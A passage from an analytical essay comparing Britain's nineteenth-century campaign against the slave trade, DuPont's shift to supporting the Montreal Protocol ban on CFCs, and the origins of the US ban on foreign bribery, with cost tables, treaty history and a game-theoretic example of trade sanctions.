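| Brazil | Search and seize ships carrying slaves until the search treaty lapsed in 1845; Brazil never ratified a clause on empty ships |
| France | Search ships under an agreement of 1831, with trials in French courts, until its suspension in 1845 |
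| United States | Nothing until 1862 |

Slave traders exploited the differences between these treaties. Before 1835, a Spanish ship fitted with shackles and a slave deck could wait off the African coast without breaking any treaty until it loaded captives. When Spain agreed to let Britain seize ships equipped this way, Portuguese papers became more useful, and many trials depended on whether a ship was really Portuguese or Spanish. Other traders used the American flag, which no treaty covered.

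These gaps allowed the slave ship *Maria da Gloria* to avoid confiscation in 1834. A British warship captured her with about 400 slaves on board, and a lieutenant, Joseph Denman, took her to Rio. The Anglo-Brazilian court there declined the case because the ship was Portuguese. Denman sailed her back across the Atlantic to the Anglo-Portuguese court at Sierra Leone, and 78 of the captives died on the way. That court returned the ship to her owner because the capture had taken place south of the equator. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, later told the judges at Rio that they had been wrong to decline the case, because the owner lived in Brazil.

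Even condemning a ship did limited damage to the slave trade. The mixed courts could not punish crews, and officials at Sierra Leone complained that freed sailors went straight onto other slave ships. Traders could also buy condemned ships at auction, until the authorities began to break some of them up.

### The naval squadron

The West Africa Squadron operated from 1819 to 1869, and its task was almost entirely to catch slavers. Before 1835 it kept fewer than ten ships on station. The number rose to about fifteen in 1835–43 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s.

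The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found from new archival data that the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s (*The long campaign*, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery*, 2025). Martinez puts the share higher, at between a sixth and a quarter in the 1830s and 1840s.

The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, equal to only about 7 percent of the 2.1 million whom traders shipped between 1811 and 1850. Gwee and Tan judge the patrols modestly successful at best. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the campaign against the Brazilian trade, cites an estimate that the navy stopped about a tenth of the traffic.

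Traders could absorb losses on this scale. They bought faster ships, sent out old ones as decoys, insured against capture and formed an association to share losses. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament after Wilberforce, quoted a saying from the Customs House that no one could suppress an illicit trade that made more than 30 percent profit.

Attacks on the slave depots did more damage. In 1840 Denman, now a captain, blockaded the Gallinas river in West Africa, captured fifteen ships, freed 800 people and burned the buildings where dealers held captives for sale. Tougher action of this kind and more seizures at sea significantly cut the trade to Brazil between mid-1839 and mid-1842. But in May 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for Denman's methods. A slave trader sued him for damages, and the case lasted until 1848, when the court found for Denman,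 according to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. By then, other officers had become more cautious.

Buxton thought patrols could never succeed while African rulers had nothing better to sell, and he proposed model farms and legitimate trade as a substitute. The government sent an expedition up the Niger in 1841 to try this. Fever killed many of its members and the plan collapsed.

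### Acting without consent, 1839 and 1845

Palmerston had already lost patience with Portugal and told the navy to seize Portuguese slavers wherever it found them. He then realised that owners could sue his officers because no treaty allowed the seizures. An act of 1839 protected the officers, extended the seizures to ships that were equipped for slaves but empty, and sent captured ships to British courts instead of mixed ones. The Duke of Wellington objected that the bill risked "universal war", and the House of Lords at first rejected it but eventually passed it.

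Portugal protested but gave way, and in 1842 it signed a treaty that closed the loopholes in earlier treaties. Slave trading under its flag then dropped sharply. Portugal was the easiest of the holdouts to coerce, since it had long depended on British money and protection, and its traders could still sail under other flags.

Parliament used the same method against Brazil in 1845. Britain had recognised Brazilian independence in 1826 on condition that Brazil abolish the trade, and the treaty declared that Brazilian slave trading would be piracy after a set date. Brazil passed a law against the trade in 1831 but hardly enforced it. When Britain's right to search Brazilian ships expired in 1845, Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, argued that any navy could seize pirates. The Aberdeen Act sent captured Brazilian ships to British courts. The government's own law officers supported the act at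 first but later doubted that it was legal.

A year later, in 1846, Britain weakened its own campaign when free traders won equal duties on foreign and colonial sugar. The higher duties on foreign sugar had been Britain's main trade measure against slave-grown produce. They had limited the British market for slave-grown sugar and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Cuban and Brazilian planters could now sell more in Britain, and they bought more Africans to grow the sugar. The navy could not make up for the loss of the duties, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had reached more than 78,000 a year, close to the record of the 1780s.

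### Coercing Brazil, 1850

In 1849, as the blockade of Buenos Aires was ending, Palmerston moved British warships from there to the Brazilian coast. A well-placed informant told their crews which ships to look for. By June 1850 the warships were entering Brazilian ports and seizing slave ships there, and at Paranaguá a British warship exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort.

On 8 July most of Brazil's deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the emperor's Council of State decided to end the trade. The council feared that a long conflict would paralyse commerce, cut off customs revenue and encourage slaves to revolt, and that Brazil might face Britain and Argentina at the same time. By September Brazil had a new law against the trade, which it enforced. The trade had virtually ended by 1853.

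Treaties as well as warships put pressure on Brazil. Its foreign minister, Paulino, told the deputies that the rest of the civilised world now opposed the trade and asked whether Brazil could "resist the torrent". Britain's legal case was weak, but no other government came to Brazil's aid. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021) describes how decades of British treaty-making produced a growing international consensus against slavery, particularly from the mid-1840s. In Stanford Law School's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law*, Martinez concludes that neither force nor law would have been enough alone. The Vienna declaration had stopped no ships, but it helped to isolate Brazil thirty-five years later.

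### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that acting against the slave trade and slavery cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid, which the recipient can spend anywhere, averaged 0.23 percent of their national product between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
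|---|---|
| Suppression, including diplomatic, legal and naval costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners after 1833 | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
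| Total as published | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95, but the published total is 1.78. The difference equals the 0.17 for exports to West Africa, so the published total may leave that item out, perhaps because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders. That would be a reasonable correction, but this explanation is a guess. Both totals round to 2 percent.

At least three-quarters of the loss is business that Britain no longer did. This part of the estimate depends on how much of the slave, sugar and export trades Britain would otherwise have kept for sixty years, which nobody can measure directly. The suppression campaign, which tried to bind rivals after Britain had left the trade, cost 0.05 percent, less than 3 percent of the total. Even a slight reduction in the losses to competitors could have covered the cost of several more squadrons.

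Popular accounts often confuse the two. The historian Lester quotes a campaigner for a naval memorial who claimed that the squadron alone, at its height, took half the naval budget and 2 percent of GDP. That GDP share is forty times Kaufmann and Pape's average for the entire suppression effort. Spending in the 1840s was certainly above the sixty-year average, but hardly forty times as high.

About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Many were sailors in the West Africa Squadron, but the figure also includes soldiers in West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials of the mixed courts. Contemporaries argued about the risk. The navy's political head put deaths at 5 percent of the squadron in 1845 and 2 percent by 1847, but the historian Philip Curtin thinks the average was closer to 20 percent.

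### The charge that Britain wanted to control the seas

French and American critics suspected that the patrols were a cover for British control of ocean trade. They had some reason to, since British searches of American merchant ships had helped to cause the War of 1812. The treaties gave both sides the right to search each other's ships, but only Britain kept enough warships off Africa to use it much, so in practice British officers did most of the searching.

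France accepted mutual search in 1831. Ten years later, after France and Britain had taken opposite sides in a crisis over Egypt and Syria, French anger at the searches turned into a major dispute. French newspapers regularly attacked Britain's motives, and some warned that in a war Britain would stir up slave revolts in the French colonies. Britain agreed to suspend the arrangement in 1845. French abolitionists had to distance themselves from British ideas to show that they were not Britain's agents. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, during its own revolution.

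The United States objected just as strongly. In 1841 Britain claimed a "right of visit", which would have let its officers check whether a ship flying the American flag was really American, but not search it for slaves. Even this limited claim contributed to a war scare, and Britain backed down.

Kaufmann and Pape find little to support the charge that Britain acted out of self-interest. Its new naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from its main trade routes and almost useless except against slavers. Cutting off the supply of slaves to Cuba and Brazil would help British planters, but by the late 1830s the planters had no political influence, and most other Britons would pay more for sugar. Britain already had the strongest navy, and it had stopped its peacetime seizures when its own courts ruled against them.

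Other historians see more mixed motives. McGregor, in a thesis on Palmerston, finds that he wanted to advance Britain's economic and imperial interests as well as to do his moral duty. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, argues that part of the British ruling class came to see abolition as a fitting goal of imperial policy. Britain's actions in Lagos give this view some support. It intervened in 1851 to install a ruler who would cooperate against the slave trade, intervened again in 1853, and annexed the town in 1861.

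On the whole, a desire to control the seas does not explain Britain's campaign well, though imperial ambition fitted easily into it. Suspicion of that motive still hurt the campaign, because Britain was asking its rivals to accept inspection by the navy they had most reason to fear. France and the United States, the rivals with the most to lose from inspection, left the largest gaps in the system for decades.

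### Why Parliament kept paying

Britain could have enforced its own ban and ignored other countries' slave trades, as the United States largely did. By the 1840s, it could have justified doing so by pointing to the expense of the patrols, the deaths of sailors, and the rise in slave exports.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute the survival of Britain's policy against the slave trade mainly to electoral politics. After the reform of 1832, the Protestant Dissenters who had organised the original campaign made up about 21 percent of voters. The two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart between 1835 and 1857, so neither could safely offend the Dissenters. In 1841 the Whig government proposed cutting the duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Partly for that reason, thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell. The policy was also helped by the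 Foreign Office's Slave Trade Department, which existed from 1821 and whose officials pursued the subject whichever party governed.

William Hutt, a free trader whose parliamentary committee had recommended in 1848 that the squadron be withdrawn, made the most serious attempt to end Britain's campaign. In 1850 he moved to end both the treaty commitments and the naval operations off Africa, but the Commons defeated his motion by 232 votes to 154.

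| Group | For ending the campaign | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and Whigs | 48 | 176 |
| Peelites (free-trade Conservatives) | 17 | 23 |
| Protectionists (other Conservatives) | 89 | 33 |

About a fifth of the Liberals and Whigs who voted backed Hutt's proposal to stop the campaign, compared with nearly three-quarters of the Protectionists. Some Liberals and Whigs may have opposed him out of loyalty to the government, because Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign if they lost. *Myths and lessons* judges that Hutt would have had more support without that threat.

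Gwee and Tan analysed the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the dominant influence. Marginal Revolution accepts this, although its author usually looks for self-interest behind political decisions. The finding is consistent with the patrols bringing no obvious material gain. It doesn't rule out the electoral explanation, because MPs with strong views on slavery often represented voters who shared them, and party and principle overlapped. The resignation threat makes it especially hard to isolate the effect of principle in the 1850 vote.

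National pride may also have helped, since some leaders thought Britain would lose prestige if it abandoned a cause the world now identified with it. Kaufmann and Pape add that acting alone may have strengthened British resolve. States that share a burden tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share. Britain had not made its commitment conditional on other states, so a foreign government's refusal gave it no agreed reason to stop.

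### Did Britain end 80 percent of the trade?

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the slave trade and attribute the rest to independent French and American decisions. Captures at sea account for far less than that, so the figure depends on crediting Britain with the decisions of Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 to enforce their own bans.

Cuba, a Spanish colony, is the more doubtful of the two. In 1840 Britain sent the abolitionist David Turnbull to Havana as consul-general to press for a register of slaves, so that officials could identify and free new arrivals. After a slave revolt in 1844 the authorities cracked down, and the next year a law forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. In 1858 the navy began seizing slavers in Cuban waters but withdrew when the Americans reacted so harshly that Britain feared they might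 take the island.

The breakthrough came in 1862, during the American Civil War, when Abraham Lincoln's government signed a treaty with Britain that let each country's navy search the other's suspected slave ships and set up mixed courts to try them. Slavers could no longer use the American flag to avoid being searched. Martinez adds that attitudes in Cuba had changed and that local officials had finally begun to enforce the law. Britain had sought this treaty for decades but could not have brought about the political change in Washington that made it possible.

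In Brazil's case, the historians discussed in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* give more weight to domestic politics. Brazil's 1831 law against the slave trade failed partly because the state was too weak to enforce it. The state faced five major provincial revolts between 1832 and 1838, and planters and merchants controlled many local militias. By 1848 a Conservative government, the strongest since independence, had rebuilt central power. Many planters had also fallen into debt to the Portuguese merchants who sold them slaves, which divided the trade's supporters. An internal memorandum suggests that the justice minister had authorised police action against traders before British pressure intensified in January 1850.

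The historian Jeffrey Needell argues that the Conservatives "chose their state over their long-term access to slave labour". He thinks the same British attack would have led to resistance and political chaos if the Liberals had been in office. Leslie Bethell gives the navy more credit, arguing that it at least greatly accelerated abolition, even if it did not cause it alone. Gwee and Tan's findings fit this middle position. They attribute the big fall in the trade to Brazil's law, and give the Aberdeen Act some credit for bringing that law about.

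The evidence favours Bethell. Brazil had been able to ignore its own law for almost twenty years, and its deputies were ready to fight three days before the Council of State gave way, so the warships very probably made a difference. But it is very unlikely that they would have worked in the 1830s, when Brazil was divided, or that Britain could have policed the Brazilian coast for ever. The 80 percent is therefore better read as the share of the trade that ended under British pressure than as the share that Britain ended.

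British pressure could have spared more people than naval captures did, even if it only hastened Brazil's decision to end its slave trade. By the mid-nineteenth century, ships under Brazilian or Portuguese flags made nearly 80 percent of slave voyages, or roughly 60,000 people a year at the export levels of the late 1840s. If British pressure brought Brazil's decision forward by only five years, it spared about 300,000 people the crossing, twice as many as the navy freed at sea in half a century.

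## How the largest CFC makers came to accept a ban

DuPont, an American company and the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), resisted most limits on them for more than ten years. It began to support limits in 1986, when it could expect its foreign rivals to face them too. Britain, by contrast, gave up the slave trade before its rivals did and then spent sixty years getting them to follow.

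CFCs are cheap, stable and non-toxic, which made them good refrigerants. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. They were later also used to propel aerosol sprays, clean metal in electronics factories, and blow the bubbles in insulating foam (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Smith (1998), a critic of the company's conduct, puts its 1985 share at 50 percent of the American market and 27 percent of the world market. Its main rivals were Allied Signal in the United States, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Montefluos in Italy.

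The stability that made CFCs useful also makes them dangerous. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, they drift in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so the same atom can react again and destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages plants. Ozone loss depends on the world's total emissions and hardly at all on where they occur, so a country that gave up CFCs on its own would still lose ozone because of other countries' emissions.

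### The promise of 1975 and the loss of aerosols

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. DuPont called it unproven, but promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. The company did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Greenpeace, which campaigned against DuPont, quotes DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine that year.

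DuPont asked legislators to wait two or three years for better science and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. Many shoppers switched to non-aerosol products without waiting, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs nationwide in aerosols and other "non-essential" uses. According to Smith, American consumption fell by half and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business.

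Aerosols were an easy target because customers could see what they were buying and could choose other sprays and packaging, whereas few people knew what circulated inside their refrigerator. Public interest faded after the aerosol ban.

European governments rejected the American approach, so ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the global market. This business probably largely disappeared instead of moving to Europe, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and companies mostly made them near their customers. The loss still left DuPont with idle factories and weak prices while its competitors kept their volume, and from 1980 the company insisted that any further controls be international.

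### Why the search for substitutes stopped

In the later 1970s DuPont spent $3–4 million a year developing substitutes. Its chemists identified several, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits on CFCs beyond aerosols and eventually ban them altogether. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal.

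The alliance soon had little to do, because National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and the new Reagan administration disliked the EPA's plans. DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes. Greenpeace treats this as a tactic to delay regulation, but Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, said the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

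Heckert's explanation is self-serving, but its economic reasoning was sound. No refrigerator maker would pay several times as much for a coolant while its competitors could still buy the old one. In the payoff example at the start, the substitute was worth 30 to the leader whatever its rivals did. But a CFC substitute was worth almost nothing until somebody restricted CFCs for everyone, and then it might be worth more than the original business.

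### Support for international limits, 1986

In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its Antarctic station was thinning sharply each spring. Satellites showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. Nobody had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural causes were responsible. Still, the "ozone hole" alarmed people more than a forecast of 2–4 percent ozone loss had, and in 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts.

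Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in American aerosol use. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the available models with rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding world production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. The EPA said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the alliance's director believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

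In September 1986 the alliance, and then DuPont, announced support for international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call this the critical moment of the controversy. Even a freeze would stop customers in a growing market from designing new products around CFCs, because the supply could no longer grow. The industry also conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, which removed its strongest argument against a phase-out.

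European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty so that it could sell them without competition from CFCs. They eventually accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth. They were probably wrong about the breakthrough, since Smith shows that DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's average until 1988. They had more reason to suspect a commercial motive, because DuPont did expect its research strength to give it an advantage in the new market. DuPont was just as wary of the Europeans, and supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no competitive advantage.

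### From a 50 percent cut to a phase-out

Governments signed *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. The EPA had wanted a full phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years. The treaty required a 50% cut by the end of the century.

Evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole came almost at once, when research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, where ozone was disappearing. Some senators asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise. In his answer of 4 March 1988, quoted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*, Heckert stood by the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

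Twenty days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production entirely. In the meantime, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland, had reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3 percent overall and up to 6 percent in winter. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody that week had discussed what the decision would cost. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect decided in 1986 and now only moved faster. A DuPont vice-president also argued that if the company waited, another producer would announce first and take the credit.

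DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, after announcing a phase-out, though it had cut production for sale by three-quarters from its 1986 level. It said it had continued partly because the American government asked it to. Owners of existing refrigerators and cars needed supplies for repairs. Smith regards the continued production as a broken promise, and it was one if the 1975 advertisements are read literally. The treaty permitted it, however, and DuPont produced less than its allowance.

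### How the treaty bound rivals

The protocol limited each country's consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. For richer countries, it froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. In London in 1990, governments changed the final step to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Parallel limits applied to production. This schedule let governments agree on a modest first step while the evidence was disputed and tighten the limits when the evidence improved.

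A company could still have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty, so the treaty restricted trade with such countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. Bans on products containing CFCs were to follow. From 1993, a richer member that exported CFCs to a non-member could no longer subtract them from its own consumption, so each tonne sold there used up part of its allowance at home. Poorer members could not export CFCs to non-members at all.

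A small example shows why such a ban can make a country want to join. Ten countries of equal size trade CFCs and refrigerators with one another. Each country gains 10 a year from trade with each partner, and giving up CFCs would cost it 30 a year. The example leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, because a country receives most of that benefit whether or not it joins.

Without a trade ban, a country trades with all nine others whether or not it joins, and earns 90. Joining leaves it 30 worse off, so nobody joins. With the ban, members and outsiders don't trade with each other.

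| Other countries already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 − 30 = 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 20 |
| 9 | 90 − 30 = 60 | 0 |

Once seven of the other nine countries have joined, each remaining country gains by joining too, although the treaty costs it as much as before. With only three members, the same ban discourages countries from joining, because a country that joins loses more trade than it keeps. A trade ban therefore needs a large group of members to start with. The protocol took effect only when at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The real ban was weaker than the one in this example because it covered CFCs and certain products containing them but left most trade unaffected.

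Trade bans worked less well on poor countries with large home markets, such as China and India, which could make CFCs for themselves. Richer countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, and poorer ones objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. The original treaty gave countries with low CFC consumption per person ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer countries added the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. If such a fund paid the full switching cost of 30 in the example, a country would gain by joining when only five others had joined. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

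The Multilateral Fund pays for particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, and it still has money to offer a country that is deciding whether to comply. Britain, by contrast, had paid Spain and Portugal in advance for treaties that neither enforced. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

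Poorer countries also wanted the technology for making substitutes. The 1990 agreement promised easier access but rejected compulsory licensing, a decision that protected DuPont and the other large producers. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because few could make the more complicated substitutes.

### What moved DuPont

DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, and company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in its decision to back the ban. A popular story nevertheless says that DuPont backed it because the patents were running out.

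DuPont said it changed its position because of the science. That explanation fits its 1988 decision, which followed the panel's report within days. It fits 1986 less well, because nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole, and DuPont's new assessment rested mainly on faster growth in production. Governments did not wait for proof either, and signed the treaty before they had the aircraft results.

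Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the largest CFC makers accepted a ban mainly because they expected to profit from it. The two main refrigerant and aerosol gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with only a few large companies able to make them. Buyers would not resist strongly, because the gas was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. These profits depended on governments removing the cheaper product. A DuPont manager later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

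DuPont did have a profit motive, but that can't explain why it changed its mind when it did. It had known about possible substitutes for years but had stopped working on them, and even after 1986 it spent little on them until the treaty was signed. If it had planned to create a new market, it would probably have prepared sooner. CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so it could afford to give them up even if the substitutes did worse than expected.

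Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont nevertheless invested more than $500 million in alternatives, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs too, and DuPont had by then supported limits on them.

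Fear of American rules best explains the timing. DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban how harmful it was to face limits that its foreign rivals escaped. In 1986 its managers expected more such limits, and an international treaty would do the company less harm. Public pressure worked mainly by strengthening this fear. Consumers had damaged the aerosol business directly in the 1970s, but they could not easily boycott refrigerators. Their alarm about the ozone hole made it believable that Congress or the EPA would act. The main evidence for this account comes from Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials. Those officials had some reason to describe the change as foresight, but less reason to invent a fear of regulation.

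Sunstein (2008) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto climate treaty because it saw very different costs and benefits in them. In 1988, the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits (in 1985 dollars), mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend heavily on how one values deaths in the distant future, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the costs had been ten times higher.

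If the estimates were even roughly right, the United States would have gained by acting alone on CFCs, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. This made the threat of domestic rules credible to DuPont. Ronald Reagan signed the ratification after a unanimous Senate vote, and Sunstein later credited cost-benefit thinking with making Reagan's government the main force behind the phase-out, as Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) reports.

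Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes this version of the history, and the lawyer Daniel Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to guide such decisions. Britain also fits Sunstein's account poorly. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that it was much more reluctant than the United States to limit CFCs, although it had the same scientific evidence. ICI still had its aerosol business and faced no comparable threat of regulation in Britain. Cost-benefit analysis probably made action easy to defend in Washington, but the position of each country's industry helped determine which governments did the analysis and acted on it.

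### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

China was supposed to stop producing CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010, the deadline for poorer countries. After that, CFC-11 emissions should have come only from old foam and equipment and declined every year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported that emissions were rising. The concentration in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. From this slowdown, the researchers estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested that the source was in the north, and other gases in the same air pointed to eastern Asia.

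Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which they chose largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed the location with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations downwind of China. They used weather models to trace each spike in CFC-11 back along the path of the air. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for roughly half of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from enough of the rest of the world to locate the remainder.

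China increased its inspections of foam factories and reported closing illegal production sites. In 2019 global emissions were about a quarter lower than in 2018 and roughly back to their level before the violation. Emissions from eastern China had also fallen. The exposure probably mattered more than any formal penalty, since the treaty's members imposed no trade sanctions on China.

The violation shows that a cheaper banned product can still tempt manufacturers decades after the leading company has left the business. Instruments in Korea and Japan detected the CFC-11 that drifted across the border, so no one had to enter a Chinese factory. British officers, by contrast, had to board slave ships and needed each country's permission to do so. Many other regions have no monitoring station nearby. At the Kigali meeting in 2026, governments discussed adding stations, especially in the global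 South, but could not agree on how to run them.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of that year.

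The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). An unusually strong ring of cold winds around the pole caused the difference. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1–2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports his estimate and says recovery is expected in the 2070s.

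A legal use of ozone-depleting chemicals may now delay the ozone layer's recovery more than the illegal production did. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that such use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that both assumptions were wrong. According to their figures, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes. At current rates, that would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, from around 2066 to around 2073. The 2022 assessment put recovery at 2040, so the two evidently measure it differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the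 dates.

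## How the United States outlawed foreign bribery and pressed its competitors to follow

The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, twenty years before its main competitors agreed to do the same. For those two decades American companies were bound by a rule that their foreign rivals escaped, the position DuPont tried to avoid after the aerosol ban. Like Britain after 1807, the government tried to bring those rivals under the same rule. It succeeded on paper and, for a time, partly in practice. In February 2025 President Donald Trump paused enforcement of the American law, arguing that it still cost American companies business.

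### Lockheed and the Act of 1977

The bribes came to light because of Watergate. Investigators tracing illegal corporate gifts to President Nixon's 1972 campaign found that companies kept secret funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, began to look into how else the companies had spent the money and found that some of it had gone to foreign officials.

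The most notorious case was Lockheed, the aircraft maker. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC began to investigate it after finding references to a "Lockheed-type" operation in the files of a competitor, Northrop. In August 1975 Lockheed admitted paying more than $200 million to foreign consultants over five years, including $106 million in Saudi Arabia. A Senate subcommittee published documents on its payments in Japan and Europe. The documents set off political crises in Japan, Italy and the Netherlands and put some of Lockheed's foreign sales at risk.

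The SEC sent its report, *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices*, to the Senate in May 1976. By then 95 companies had disclosed improper payments abroad, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and the total reached several hundred before Congress acted. One investigator guessed that half of the Fortune 500 had made illegal payments.

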